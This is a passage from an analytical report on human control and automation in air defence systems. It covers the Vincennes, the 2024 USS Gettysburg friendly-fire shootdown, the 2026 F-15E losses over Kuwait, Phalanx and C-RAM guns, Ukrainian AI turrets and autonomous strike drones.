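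The paper also says that Aegis had identified the aircraft as civilian. The system recorded a civil code and a climbing track, but the crew first labelled the aircraft "unknown, assumed enemy". Crowe pointed out that the Navy had never advertised Aegis as able to identify an aircraft's type. The crew failed to put together the evidence Aegis displayed, rather than overruling a correct answer from it, and that failure is harder to correct through training than distrust of a machine.

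The Vincennes held the Navy's top readiness rating, and in May 1988 its crew had practised picking out attackers among ordinary air traffic in the Philippines. But it missed two exercises designed for the Gulf because it deployed early. Fogarty wanted future drills to include target drones flying like airliners close to simulated attackers. Bode and Watts call rigorous training necessary but "not a panacea", and this case supports that view. Their argument that machine speed makes human control meaningless fits the case less well, because the crew had seven minutes and was firing by hand.

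The two systems also differ in ways that training does not explain. Aegis crews write their own firing rules, while Scharre describes Patriot crews in 2003 as choosing among a few modes whose rules engineers had written years before. Patriot's 1987 manual shows that crews could adjust more than he suggests, but they could not write a new rule. Patriot batteries were also on alert around the clock in airspace full of friendly aircraft, whereas Aegis captains usually sail with no doctrine active. Aegis's good safety record therefore partly reflects how seldom its automatic mode was on.

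The Navy's clearest advantage is therefore its procedure, which keeps automatic fire off by default and requires a senior officer to switch it on. But that procedure does not protect against a mistaken human order, and in 1988 the admiral's staff did not stop one. Rogers asked for their agreement before firing, and they gave it after telling him to warn the aircraft first. They had no usable live data link, so they relied on the Vincennes's report that the aircraft was an F-14. When Scharre wrote, the Navy had gone nearly thirty years without a similar incident. In December 2024 another Aegis cruiser, USS Gettysburg, shot down an American fighter over the Red Sea, again on human orders.

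## USS Gettysburg, 2024: a friendly aircraft shot down on human orders

The cruiser USS Gettysburg ran air defence for the strike group of the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman, which entered the Red Sea in mid-December 2024 to fight the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement that controls much of Yemen. Early on 22 December the cruiser fired two missiles at American F/A-18s returning to the carrier. One missile destroyed a jet, whose two crew members ejected and survived, and the other narrowly missed a second jet. The cruiser also targeted a third aircraft but did not fire.

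The Navy published its 152-page investigation in December 2025 and blacked out much of it. Journalists have quoted the rest at length, most fully in Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) and TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*.

### The night of the shootdown

The strike group launched its first attack on Yemen at about 17:00 UTC (20:00 in Yemen) on 21 December. Gettysburg had rejoined the carrier three days earlier and had taken no part in the planning. According to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025), the team in the cruiser's combat information center did not understand when the strike would happen or how the aircraft would leave and return.

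Link 16, which should have shown each ship where the friendly jets were, failed at about 18:00 and stayed down until just after 21:00. The Houthis retaliated earlier than the crew expected. Fabey's *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* describes several hours of defence against drones and anti-ship cruise missiles. TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released* cites a US official as saying the group shot down two of each. Commanders also moved some of the strike jets to air defence. This surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors with his concerns.

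When the defending jets received orders to return, a new watch was taking over on the cruiser and did not know that its IFF was malfunctioning. A helicopter was landing on the ship, so the crew had cut back the main radar's coverage. The radar aircraft overhead also had a fault. Some radio messages about the returning jets went unanswered, and observers on Gettysburg believed that every friendly aircraft had landed. The jets still in the air appeared as unknown tracks, and the crew took them for cruise missiles.

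At 23:25 UTC the ship fired at an F/A-18F that had been refuelling other aircraft. The jet's crew saw the launch and thought the missile was aimed at a drone they had been looking for, until it turned towards them. They ejected just before it hit. Ninety-two seconds later, according to WHRO's *Navy finds USS Truman’s stint in Red Sea was marred* (2025), the ship fired at a second jet, which had recently taken fuel from the first. The pilot switched on his afterburners and was about to eject when he saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane lengths behind him.

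It is unclear why that missile missed. The Washington Times (2025) wrote that it deactivated before impact, while the aircrew saw it explode in the water. If someone on Gettysburg had deactivated it, the ship's crew would have caught its error in time, but the published accounts mention no such order. The ship's crew did stop before firing at the third aircraft, because someone on board yelled "abort".

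### Who ordered the shots

The investigators held Hodges responsible for both launches. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025) quotes their finding that his decision to engage the jets was "neither reasonable nor prudent". In another passage, quoted by TWZ, they called the decision wrong in light of all the information available to him.

Hodges very probably ordered both shots, as Captain Rogers had on the Vincennes, although no published account gives the Aegis setting in use. In Auto-Special, the ship could have launched by itself under a rule that Hodges had activated, and he would still have been responsible. But investigators would then have had reason to criticise the rule, and the quoted findings instead concern what he and his team knew about these particular tracks. The Navy removed all names from the report, so the sailors who carried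 out the orders and the one who called the abort are unknown.

The strike group's staff could have overruled him. The group's commander, an admiral, lets subordinates act on their own judgement but can cancel any of their orders, an arrangement the Navy calls command by negation. For almost five minutes after the first report of an engagement, the battle watch captain, the staff officer on duty, gave no order to hold or cease fire. Investigators found that the admiral should have stopped the second shot, according to Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night*. The Army and Air Force had responded to the 2003 Patriot losses partly by adding people above the crew. The strike group already had such people, but they did not intervene in the 92 seconds between the two shots.

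### The people who knew

In Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*, Kevin Eyer, a retired officer who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described several people who had evidence that the jet was friendly. He wrote in February 2025, before the Navy released its report, and did not name his sources. The table combines his account with journalists' later coverage of the report.

| Who | What they knew or saw | What came of it |
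|---|---|---|
| An operator on Gettysburg | The jet had earlier sent a correct Mode 5 IFF reply | Did not stop the shot after the radar picked the jet up again as a missile |
| A second operator on Gettysburg | The jet's radar emissions matched an F/A-18 | Reported it by pressing a button, and the message got stuck in the ship's computers |
| A woman on the carrier | The jet was friendly | Said so on the air defence radio circuit, but not insistently enough |
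| The strike group's legal officer | Friendly tracks where the ship had reported a missile | Noticed at 23:25, as the shooting began |
| An unidentified voice on the radio | The ship was firing at friendly aircraft | Called "Stop shooting at us"; no cease-fire order followed for minutes |
| Someone on Gettysburg | Not reported | Yelled "abort", which saved the third jet |

The first three rows are the weakest evidence, because nothing published from the report confirms what these people did. But Eyer was right about much of the equipment. He wrote that three kinds of message were getting stuck in the Aegis software: IFF replies, reports from the operators who identify radar emissions, and the position messages that jets broadcast over Link 16. The report lists faults in the IFF and in the Link 16 position messages. Eyer also wrote that the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 at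 all. From the ship, that would have looked the same as its messages getting stuck.

The investigators concluded that watchstanders across the group had enough information and time to prevent the shootdown but failed to give "forceful backup", the Navy's term for insisting, to a senior officer if necessary, that something is wrong. By Eyer's account, at least one person did speak up and failed to get through. Operators also had reason to think that pressing the correct button was enough, since the system existed to carry such reports. Teaching sailors to repeat their reports aloud would help in a case like this, but it would not fix the button.

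### What a missing reply was worth

Investigators also found that the crew relied too much on the accuracy of the ship's technology. The Maritime Executive's *USN Incident Reports on Truman’s Deployment Cite Preventable Errors* (2025) summarises this as relying on technology instead of judgement. The term automation bias fits, although the ship's computers marked the jets "unknown" rather than misidentifying them. The crew inferred that the jets were not friendly because it assumed that IFF and Link 16 were working and would have identified a friendly jet.

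The meaning of a missing reply depends on how often friendly replies reach the screen. Suppose that a ship sees *m* missiles and *j* friendly jets, that missiles never send a correct reply, and that the system displays a share *r* of the jets' replies. Among the tracks without a reply, the share that are missiles is:

m ÷ (m + j × (1 − r))

The figures below are invented, with nine jets for every missile.

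| Share of friendly replies displayed | Silent tracks per 100 missiles and 900 jets | Chance that a silent track is a missile |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 100 missiles, 9 jets | 92% |
| 90% | 100 missiles, 90 jets | 53% |
| 50% | 100 missiles, 450 jets | 18% |
| None | 100 missiles, 900 jets | 10% |

Sailors told the investigators that Gettysburg's IFF had been failing intermittently: old replies stayed on the display, Mode 5 replies did not appear, and replies did not match the tracks from CEC, a network through which ships share radar data. An officer who thinks the IFF is working perfectly can reasonably treat a missing reply as strong evidence of an attack, but if the IFF is dead, a missing reply is no evidence at all. The outgoing watch may have known how little a missing reply meant, but the incoming watch did not.

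A warning at the change of watch might still have left the crew just as sure that they were tracking a missile, because they also mistakenly believed that all the friendly jets had landed. That belief makes *j* zero in the formula, and then every silent track is a missile whether or not the IFF is working.

Eyer adds that a group under air attack has a duty to kill anything "not positively identified as friendly". This puts the burden of proof on the aircraft, much as the reasoning Crowe attributed to the Vincennes's captain did. A friendly jet can usually identify itself automatically, but not if its reply gets stuck in the ship's computers.

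### Why the captain's approval did not help

A person who must approve each shot can catch a machine's error only by using information the machine lacks. If a computer and a captain each misidentify one track in 20, for unrelated reasons, both will be wrong about only one track in 400. If the captain relies entirely on the computer's display, both will be wrong about one track in 20, and requiring approval will catch none of the computer's errors.

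Gettysburg was close to the second case. Hodges got his information from a team reading Aegis displays, and the investigators wrote that he had "low situational awareness" that the team could not help him regain. Before any launch, the missile system also sends its own IFF challenge and, according to Eyer, will not fire at a target that gives a correct Mode 5 reply. That automatic check depended on the same failing function. A single fault therefore weakened what looked like three safeguards: the label on the track, the captain's judgement and the last check before launch.

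Human approval worked in this incident when information from outside the display reached the people who were about to fire. A human decision to abort saved the third jet. The evidence that could have saved the first jet included a voice on the radio and a sailor's memory of an earlier reply, and a person could have weighed both.

### Training, equipment and blame

U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), the official summary, gives three contributing causes: too little joint training, weak backup for the captain from his crew, and poor teamwork across the group. The report's figures support the first. Gettysburg had operated with the group on only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown. A ten-day exercise for the whole group had shrunk to two days because the Navy was short of refuelling ships on the East Coast. A strike group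 official told the investigators that the units had just worked through a list of tasks, with no time to try another approach when something failed. Some of the cruiser's watchstanders had also been on duty for more than nine hours.

The summary does not mention the equipment. The Aviationist wrote that no mechanical failure contributed, although the same article lists faults in the IFF and in the radar aircraft. The Navy's spending suggests that it took the equipment faults seriously. A senior officer told reporters that it had put more than $55 million into correcting Aegis deficiencies since the shootdown. For comparison, the Navy valued another F/A-18F that it lost in May 2025 at $60 million. Another officer said the IFF fault affected ships "across the board", not only cruisers. By then, the Navy had sent more than 30 warships into the same fighting.

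Gettysburg's crew had seen the symptoms for weeks. Eyer wrote that the Navy's engineers had delivered the software with known faults without telling the ship, which would explain why sailors noticed dropouts without knowing the cause. But the ship had not properly reported its failing systems either, and the strike group had done little about the IFF problems. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted part of the responsibility, writing that he had failed to assess the total risk from the group's equipment and proficiency.

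The Navy also set up 15 training initiatives, but no public evidence shows whether they have worked. It has not published the punishments. Hodges took command in February 2023 and handed over at a ceremony on 30 January 2025, so he served a normal two-year tour. Several outlets wrote that the Navy "relieved" him, but sailors use that word for any handover, not only for a dismissal, and U.S. Navy's *Gettysburg Holds At-Sea Change of Command Ceremony* (2025) uses it for his successor taking over. Eyer still thinks Hodges's career is over, and warns that blaming one captain lets the Navy avoid harder questions about its software and its habit of deploying ships that are not ready.

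### Three F-15Es over Kuwait, March 2026

Fourteen months after the Gettysburg shootdown, friendly fire brought down three American F-15E fighters over Kuwait soon after 7 a.m. local time on 2 March 2026, during the war with Iran. No ship's crew was involved. The first official statement, CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026), said that "Kuwaiti air defenses" had shot them down by mistake during an attack by Iranian aircraft, ballistic missiles and drones. All six airmen ejected and survived.

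Many people took CENTCOM's wording to mean a missile battery on the ground. A day later Rogoway (2026), the editor of TWZ, relayed a Wall Street Journal report that a single Kuwaiti F/A-18 had fired three missiles and hit all three aircraft. The newspaper cited three sources familiar with the initial reports. Their account does not contradict CENTCOM's wording, because a fighter hunting drones is also part of a country's air defences.

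Rogoway could not confirm the report but thought the physical evidence fitted it. Video showed one F-15E spinning down with its engines on fire and its tail fins gone, which suggested to him that a small warhead had struck from behind. A large surface-to-air missile usually does more damage, and three such hits would probably have killed someone. Survival alone proves little, since the crew shot down by a missile from the Gettysburg also lived. They had seen it coming, however, and a heat-seeking missile from another fighter gives the target almost no warning.

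These accounts date from the first two days, when the investigation had just begun, so the shooter's identity rests on initial reports. If they are right, the case is simpler than the Gettysburg shootdown, because one pilot picked the targets and fired in daylight, with no control room or automatic mode involved. He fired at three allied aircraft in turn. On Gettysburg, too, the second shot followed the first without anyone reconsidering the belief behind it. Requiring a separate approval for each shot limits how many missiles one decision can release, but a person who has already misread the situation may repeat the same mistake with each approval.

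The accounts do not establish what the Kuwaiti pilot saw, whether the F-15Es were answering IFF or whether a ground controller had cleared him to fire. Iranian drones were entering Kuwaiti airspace, and one had hit a base and killed six Americans, so he had reason to expect hostile aircraft, although an F-15E looks nothing like a drone. If a controller had told him the aircraft were Iranian, the false information would have come from the ground, and his situation would have been closer to that of Hodges.

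### Would more automation have saved the jets?

A person chose to take each of the mistaken shots over the Red Sea and, if the initial reports hold, over Kuwait, which might suggest that a computer should have made the decision. People made the same kind of mistake long before they had computers. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Friend or Foe* (1989) describes the Allied invasion of Sicily in 1943, when gunners on ships and on the beach fired on 144 American transport planes carrying paratroopers, destroying 23 and badly damaging 37. The gunners saw objects on parachutes and suspected that they were mines.

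The Gettysburg case is a good argument for automating the checks before a shot. Evidence that the jets were friendly was spread across several consoles, and the crew failed to put it together. Software does not tire after nine hours on duty or lose track of a fault at a change of watch. A program that combined the earlier Mode 5 reply, the radar emissions and the Link 16 position into one label might have marked the jets as friendly, which would have been grounds for the missile system to block the captain's order.

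The incident is a much weaker case for automating the shot itself. According to Eyer, the messages got stuck in Command and Decision, the same Aegis program that carries out automatic firing rules, so in Auto-Special the system would have been missing the same replies. Under the hypothetical rule for sea-skimming missiles, which Iran Air 655 would not have met, the fault would have made the F/A-18s meet the condition "no reply to IFF", and their safety would have depended on the conditions for speed and altitude. A jet slowing down to land would probably have been too slow to trigger the rule, which favours a narrow automatic rule over a frightened crew. But if a captain had turned Eyer's instruction to kill anything not positively friendly into a rule, the computer would have fired at all three jets.

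Automatic fire would also have left people less time to correct the error. Someone yelled "abort" before the ship fired at the third jet, which worked because the launch still needed human action. The strike group staff, who took almost five minutes to react, would have had even less chance of stopping an Auto-Special launch.

The cases are also weak evidence of which method leads to fewer mistakes. If most captains keep Auto-Special off, as Galluch advised, humans make nearly all Aegis firing decisions, and so nearly all the wrong ones. A fair comparison needs the number of errors per engagement in each mode, with a similar mix of friendly and enemy aircraft nearby, and the Navy has not published those figures. Heavily automated systems also shoot down friendly jets, as Patriot did in 2003.

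It is hard to decide what an automatic check should do when its data fail. The Aegis check stops a shot when it receives a correct friendly reply, and allows the shot when it receives nothing. Patriot's computer in 1987 skipped the IFF challenge if the equipment was not working. Engineers could reverse this, so that a ship cannot fire unless its IFF is known to be working. That would probably have kept the ship from firing on either F/A-18. But Gettysburg's IFF had been failing for weeks, so the rule could also have kept it from firing at real threats, and the strike group had to stop two cruise missiles that same night.

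## Automatic guns and drone defences: Phalanx to the present

The designers of the Phalanx ship gun avoided the problem of missing IFF replies by leaving IFF out. According to NavWeaps, a reference site on naval weapons, the ship version's software instead picks targets by how they move. The Navy could accept this because the gun covers only a small area of sky, usually over open sea, and fires at things about to hit the ship. Armed forces have since moved the gun ashore, where friendly aircraft fly within its range. They have also used it and newer guns against drones, which move much more like friendly aircraft than missiles do.

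### Search, track and fire

In October 1967 Egyptian boats sank the Israeli destroyer Eilat with missiles. Navies had prepared to fight piloted aircraft and had little that could stop a small missile skimming the sea. The US Navy tried a prototype Phalanx in 1973 and installed the first production guns on the carrier Coral Sea in 1980. By 2017 manufacturers had built 850 for 24 countries, according to Watts and Bode's (2021) survey of 28 systems, *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)*, which accompanies *Meaning-less Human Control*.

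One radar on the gun searches the sky. When it finds an object, the software starts tracking the object and checks three conditions. The object must be coming closer, it must be able to turn and hit the ship, and its speed must lie between a minimum and a maximum, which the operator can adjust. If it meets all three, a second radar locks on and the gun opens fire.

This second radar follows both the target and the bullets. The computer measures the gap between them and keeps turning the gun to close it, a process engineers call a closed loop. The gun stops firing when the target disappears from the radar, or breaks up and abruptly changes speed and direction. It then turns to the next target, and the software can process up to six.

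The table combines the distances that NavWeaps gives with two assumed missile speeds. The faster one is about twice the speed of sound.

| Distance from the ship | What happens in automatic mode | Seconds to impact at 550 knots | Seconds to impact at 1,300 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 nautical miles | The software opens a track | 65 | 28 |
| 5 nautical miles | The fire-control radar locks on | 33 | 14 |
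| 2 nautical miles | The gun opens fire | 13 | 6 |
| 1,625 yards | The target is within the gun's maximum effective range | 5 | 2 |

The slower missile leaves about 20 seconds between lock-on and the first round, enough for an alert officer to approve a single shot. The faster one leaves eight seconds, which is less than Bertuccelli's quickest estimate of ten seconds for a Patriot crew to verify a target. If several missiles arrive together, even the slower kind leaves too little time to approve each shot. The crew may also start late, because a missile that gets this close has already passed the ship's longer-range weapons. Watts and Bode report that crews use automatic mode when they think they have no time to deliberate, and can otherwise fire manually.

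On 30 January 2024 the destroyer USS Gravely shot down a Houthi missile in the Red Sea with its Phalanx. A senior defence official told Military Times (2024) that the missile had come within a nautical mile of the ship, but would not explain why longer-range weapons had not been used. Lendon, in *A Houthi missile was just seconds from hitting a US warship*, called it the gun's first use in that conflict. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, wrote that missiles of the likely type fly at around 1,100 kilometres an hour. At that speed a missile covers the last mile in five or six seconds, which is hardly enough time for a person to judge the target and approve a burst.

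Phalanx's automatic fire has several limits. The gun's effective range is about 1,500 metres, so it cannot reach an airliner at cruising height. The system does not target objects flying away from the ship. A full magazine of 1,550 rounds lasts about 20 seconds at the top rate of fire, which limits how much firing can follow from one decision. The crew also has to switch automatic mode on. When Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS Stark in 1987, its Phalanx was on standby and did not fire.

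### Accidents at sea

On 25 February 1991, the day a Scud got past the Patriot battery at Dhahran, a Phalanx in automatic mode hit the American battleship USS Missouri. Missouri and other warships were shelling an Iraqi-held island when a Silkworm anti-ship missile came at them from the shore. Missouri fired chaff, which creates a false target for radar-guided missiles. The Phalanx, on the frigate USS Jarrett two or three miles away, fired a short burst at the chaff.

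The US Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* relies on the battleship's former executive officer, who estimated that four rounds hit. Three bounced off and the fourth went through a guest cabin. There were no casualties. A British destroyer shot down the Silkworm.

The Department of Defense calls the burst a malfunction but does not identify the fault. Chaff drifts slowly and should have failed the minimum-speed condition, which suggests a fault or a badly set limit. Even so, chaff is designed to look like a target on radar, so using it near an automatic gun is risky. The gun's short effective range did not protect Missouri, because its bullets can travel about 5,500 metres, more than three times the range at which they are effective against a missile. Phalanx has software and mechanical stops that keep it from hitting its own ship, but they do not protect ships alongside.

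The second accident happened on 4 June 1996, during an exercise about 1,500 miles west of Hawaii. A US Navy A-6 attack jet was towing a target past the Japanese destroyer Yugiri at 700 feet. The ship's crew was supposed to identify the jet and then shoot at the target behind it. The Phalanx locked on to the jet instead and shot it down. Both airmen ejected and survived.

Early accounts blamed a mechanical fault, but a review board later found human error, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane*. The board concluded that the gun was under manual control and that the gunnery officer had ordered it to fire before the jet left its engagement zone. Japan temporarily banned live ammunition in exercises.

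American officials said the tow cable kept the target about 2.5 miles behind the jet, but a Japanese official said 100 metres. At the jet's speed of 340 knots, the target would have trailed by about 25 seconds on the longer cable and half a second on the shorter one, too little for any officer or computer to separate them safely. The board's finding that the officer fired too early makes more sense with the longer cable.

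Such errors predate automatic guns. The NavWeaps page gives a first-hand account of a 1967 firing exercise in which a ship's older fire-control radar locked on to the tow cable and followed it towards the aircraft until a shell cut the cable.

From 1999 the Navy fielded Phalanx Block 1B, which could also fire at helicopters, slow aircraft and small boats. These are easier than missiles to confuse with friendly or civilian traffic, and the upgrade added cameras and control stations so that operators could look at a target before firing. Early versions needed a person to aim at small boats. The Navy had widened the range of targets while giving the operator more to do, and the Army had not managed to do both when it upgraded Patriot against ballistic missiles.

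### The gun moves ashore

In June 2004 the American-led command in Iraq sent the Pentagon an urgent request for protection against rocket and mortar attacks on its bases. The response was C-RAM, short for counter-rocket, artillery and mortar, a network of radars and alarms with a trailer-mounted Phalanx gun. The alarms arrived in February 2005 and the first gun that May, according to *Counter-Rocket, Artillery, Mortar (C-RAM)*, a report by the Pentagon's test office.

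A gun designed without identification friend or foe (IFF) is dangerous on a base because helicopters and transport aircraft fly within its range. Rounds that miss may also fall on people. C-RAM's stated purpose included letting commanders hit incoming fire without shooting down aircraft or causing damage on the ground.

Two Army news features describe how crews did this. *Fort Sill Soldiers train C-RAM sailors* (Brabenec, 2009) covered a ten-week course in Oklahoma, where soldiers watched the airspace from an operations cell and sailors ran the guns. *Iron Shield mission forges Army, Navy bond* (Alperin, 2009) reported from a base in Iraq that the gun fired only after confirmation of an incoming mortar round.

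| Feature | Phalanx on a ship | Phalanx on a base in Iraq |
|---|---|---|
| Targets | Objects moving fast towards the ship | Rockets and mortar rounds inside a set threat zone |
| Surroundings | Usually open sea | Friendly aircraft overhead, soldiers and civilians below |
| Detection | The gun's own radars, sometimes with data from Aegis | Several radars with overlapping sectors |
| Permission to fire | Crew switches on automatic mode | Operations cell approves, and the gun's operators make a last check for friendly aircraft |
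| Ammunition | Solid metal rounds | Explosive rounds that destroy themselves when their tracer burns out |

The Army could not change the surroundings, so it restricted almost everything else. Human approval was workable partly because the other radars could detect a round before it came near the gun. A mortar round also flies in an arc that no aircraft follows, so once the radars have plotted part of the arc, the crew can be fairly sure the target is not a helicopter.

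Bode and Watts argue that automation has moved air defence operators from active control to passive supervision. The land Phalanx is a counterexample, since soldiers approved shots that the ship version would have fired automatically. The features do not specify whether one approval covered a single round or a whole salvo, and a soldier who approves within seconds on radar evidence alone may add little. Still, the operators were checking for one specific danger, a friendly aircraft in the line of fire, which is more manageable than the general watch that Patriot crews kept in 2003.

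The test office found C-RAM very effective in reducing casualties, but that judgement covers the alarms as well as the gun. By 2008 a spokesman for the manufacturer, Raytheon, was crediting the system with defeating 105 attacks. Without the number of attacks that got through, the figure is weak evidence of how reliable the gun was. The test office also described the crews' tactics as ad hoc, worked out in demonstrations and in Iraq, so the safeguards depended on what each new crew learned from the last.

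Germany put the human decision at the point of activation. Its MANTIS guns, which the German military ordered to protect its bases in Afghanistan, use up to six 35-millimetre cannon against the same kinds of attack. According to Watts and Bode, operators assess the air situation and decide whether to switch the system on. It then works automatically, though they can shut it down quickly if a target is wrong or the situation changes. MANTIS was therefore automatic in the terms used for Patriot, whereas the American gun ashore was semi-automatic. With MANTIS, the safety of friendly aircraft depends heavily on whether somebody has cleared the airspace before activation.

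### From mortar rounds to drones

Unlike a mortar round, a drone flies level and can turn, and on radar it may resemble a light aircraft, a bird or a friendly drone. Although the gun had hardly changed, the US Army lost one of its best safeguards ashore when it began using C-RAM against drones, because it could no longer rely on the target following a mortar's arc.

Between August 2023 and April 2024, militias carried out more than 170 attacks with drones, rockets and missiles on bases in Iraq and Syria that one American brigade was defending. Two of its battalion commanders, Max Ferguson and Russell Lemler, described the fighting in an article for West Point's Modern War Institute. At each base, a team of nine or more people watched the radars from a defence centre. An officer called the battle captain identified each track, usually without being able to see the object, and chose whether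 to use a missile, a gun, a laser or jamming. Crews identified tracks by their bearing, altitude, range and speed. For example, a track at 30,000 feet could not be a small attack drone.

A person stayed in the loop, which was possible because drones mostly came one or two at a time. Even so, early versions of the radar software needed up to 14 mouse clicks to check a suspicious track and launch a weapon at it. If each click takes a second, a drone flying at 50 metres a second covers 700 metres in 14 clicks, and the land Phalanx reaches only about a kilometre. A second drone close behind would probably arrive before the crew could deal with it.

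Ferguson and Lemler wanted engineers to reduce the number of clicks, and Hawley had made a similar criticism of Patriot's keys and switches in 1994. But some of the clicks were for examining the track, so whether a faster interface widens the autonomy envelope depends on which clicks the programmers remove. A button that opens the right data at once helps the battle captain judge the track, while a single "identify and fire" button would encourage approval without a check.

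The officers also say that, for several months, interceptor missiles blew themselves up before reaching drones, or would not launch at all, when the drones were too close to the base. Nobody on the bases knew about this limit, which software engineers had programmed as a safety feature and had not explained well to commanders. The crews at Dhahran had also not known their weapon's limits.

Once commanders understood the setting, they changed it case by case, and the share of successful interceptions rose greatly, though the article gives no figures. This is one of the clearest recorded examples of a limit that widened soon after a weapon entered combat. The reason was sound, since a drone that gets through can kill people, but so can an interceptor that explodes low over a base. The officers let commanders make that judgement because they could weigh the two dangers on the spot, which engineers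 at home could not do. The engineers could, however, have listed every adjustable setting in the crews' training.

The brigade tested newer weapons during the deployment, firing lasers and several types of missile at friendly drones. The tests gave false confidence because these drones were made of different materials from the enemy's and were easier to bring down. In combat, a laser might destroy a drone or only singe its paint.

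The older gun remained in use. On 17 March 2026, during the war with Iran, at least three drones flew towards the American embassy in Baghdad. C-RAM shot down two, and the third fell inside the compound and started a fire, according to SOFX, a military news site. Army Recognition, a defence trade publication, took the episode as proof that the gun had become a defence against several kinds of threat, and stressed that its bullets are much cheaper than missiles. The sample is small, however, and missing one drone is a serious failure for a last layer of defence. The episode also does not show the risk to friendly aircraft, which depends on who else was flying over Baghdad that night and who approved the shots.

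### Gun turrets and interceptor drones in Ukraine

In October 2025 Russia launched about 5,300 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine, an average of about 170 a night, and 222 cruise and ballistic missiles, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper by Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande for the American think tank CSIS. A single propeller drone is slow enough for a person to approve the shot in time, so the main difficulty for a crew under a saturation attack is now the number of shots to approve.

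In Ukraine's mobile gun teams, a soldier finds the drone, aims and fires. In October 2026 the Air Force announced that automated turrets were taking over part of this work. The turrets aim with cameras and machine vision. Air Force spokesman Yurii Ihnat said they had shot down jet-powered drones for the first time, including the Geran-5, according to The Village Україна's *Сили оборони вперше збили російські реактивні дрони з роботизованих турелей* (2026). Defense Express' *Ukraine's Automated Turrets Using AI Have Shot Down russian Geran-5 Jet-Powered Drones* reported the same interceptions.

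The number of turrets is small. *Ukraine says using AI robot guns to shoot down new Russian drones* (2026), from the Singaporean broadcaster CNA, reported 12. NV's *How Ukrainian AI-guided robotic turrets down Russian jet drones with shrapnel clouds* (2026) reported more than a dozen near Kyiv. Anatoliy Khrapchynskyi, a reserve officer who works in the defence industry, told NV that the turrets hit drones on their final approach.

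Jet engines weaken the case for requiring human approval because they leave less time for it. If a gun can engage a drone over its last 1,500 metres, a propeller drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour is in range for 30 seconds, and a jet drone flying at 500 is in range for 11. A soldier could approve fire on the propeller drone without losing much firing time. Taking ten seconds to decide on the jet drone would leave about one second to fire, unless another sensor had already identified it and the soldier could give approval earlier.

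It is unclear how much of the firing process Ukrainian operators must approve. Descriptions such as "AI-controlled" could refer to a gun that only aims itself or one that also fires without human approval. Ihor Romanenko, a retired lieutenant general, said in 24 Канал's *Суттєво посилили ППО* (2026) that few details were available. The most enthusiastic account, *Ukraine’s New AI-Powered Turret—Sky Sentinel—Is Already Shooting Down Russia’s Fastest Drones*, follows one turret from prototype to combat and was published by UNITED24 Media, the outlet of the state's fundraising platform. The public evidence supports only the conclusion that a small number of self-aiming guns have shot down some fast drones. Calculating a hit rate would require knowing how many drones flew past them.

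Whether a soldier or the system decides to fire, a turret near Kyiv poses the same danger as the Phalanx in Iraq, because it stands among houses and its rounds come down nearby. Civil aircraft no longer fly over Ukraine in wartime, but Ukrainian fighters and helicopters also hunt drones at night. Fixed arcs of fire and hours of operation for the turrets would protect those pilots without requiring a soldier to recognise each silhouette in a few seconds.

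Ukraine also uses interceptor drones against Shaheds. Radar usually finds the attacker first, and a pilot on the ground then flies a small, fast drone into it or detonates the drone beside it. The pilot sees the target through the drone's camera and can turn away until the last moments. This gives the pilot a better look at the target than a Patriot operator gets, but each interception requires its own pilot.

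Bondar and Mande write that automatic target recognition and help with navigation are already routine in Ukrainian drones in general. If software takes over an interceptor's final approach, the pilot still chooses the target but no longer steers the drone into it. Letting the drone search for targets itself would be a larger step, because the pilot would no longer look at the target either.

### Israel's layered defences

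Israel covers different ranges with Iron Dome for rockets and drones, David's Sling for larger missiles and Arrow for long-range ballistic missiles. Iron Dome's computer predicts where each rocket will land, and the system normally ignores those heading for open ground. This narrows automatic fire and saves interceptors, as similar predictions did in 2003 when Patriot batteries let six Iraqi missiles pass.

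The method suits rockets, whose path is fixed once the motor burns out. It works badly for drones that can turn, since they have no fixed impact point. As drones make up more of an attack, the computer can rule out fewer targets this way, and the crew or some other rule has to decide which ones to shoot. Israel does not publish the settings its crews use during a large raid, so outsiders cannot tell how often operators approve each launch and how often they only supervise.

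### Strike drones that choose their own targets

Every weapon described so far fires at targets that approach it. The same software can also guide drones that search for targets, and jamming gives armies a reason to use it this way. Most strike drones need a constant radio link to a pilot, and they usually crash or drift off course if electronic warfare, hills or distance cut that link. Bondar and Mande estimate that one attack by a small piloted drone takes three to six people, including a commander who decides whether to engage. Software that recognises targets could save most of that labour and keep the drone useful after it loses its signal.

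The paper names the Russian V2U as the drone that has come closest to full autonomy, but it is inconsistent about how close. It first calls the V2U fully autonomous, while adding that nobody has fielded a drone that does everything by itself from launch to strike. Later it says that Russia is already fielding fully autonomous systems in Ukraine. The more cautious account is easier to believe, because it fits a drone that can find its way and pick a target in some conditions while people still choose the area, the type of target and the moment of launch. The paper also argues that the United States should experiment faster with autonomy, which is a reason to present Russia as far ahead.

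Even on the cautious reading, such a drone can act on its own in a much wider range of situations than a gun. A Phalanx considers only objects closing on the ship at speed, within a few miles, and its crew can switch it off. A lorry on a road gives no comparable sign that it is a target, and an army lorry, a captured one and a farmer's may look the same on camera. The drone could cover many square kilometres, and its designers cannot know who will be there.

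A drone built to keep working without a radio link is also harder to supervise. Its operator may be unable to stop it in flight, so people can control it only before launch, by setting the search area, a time limit and the list of target types. These correspond to the settings on an Aegis doctrine statement, but an Aegis crew can test its statements against local traffic in advance and turn the key back to red if something looks wrong.

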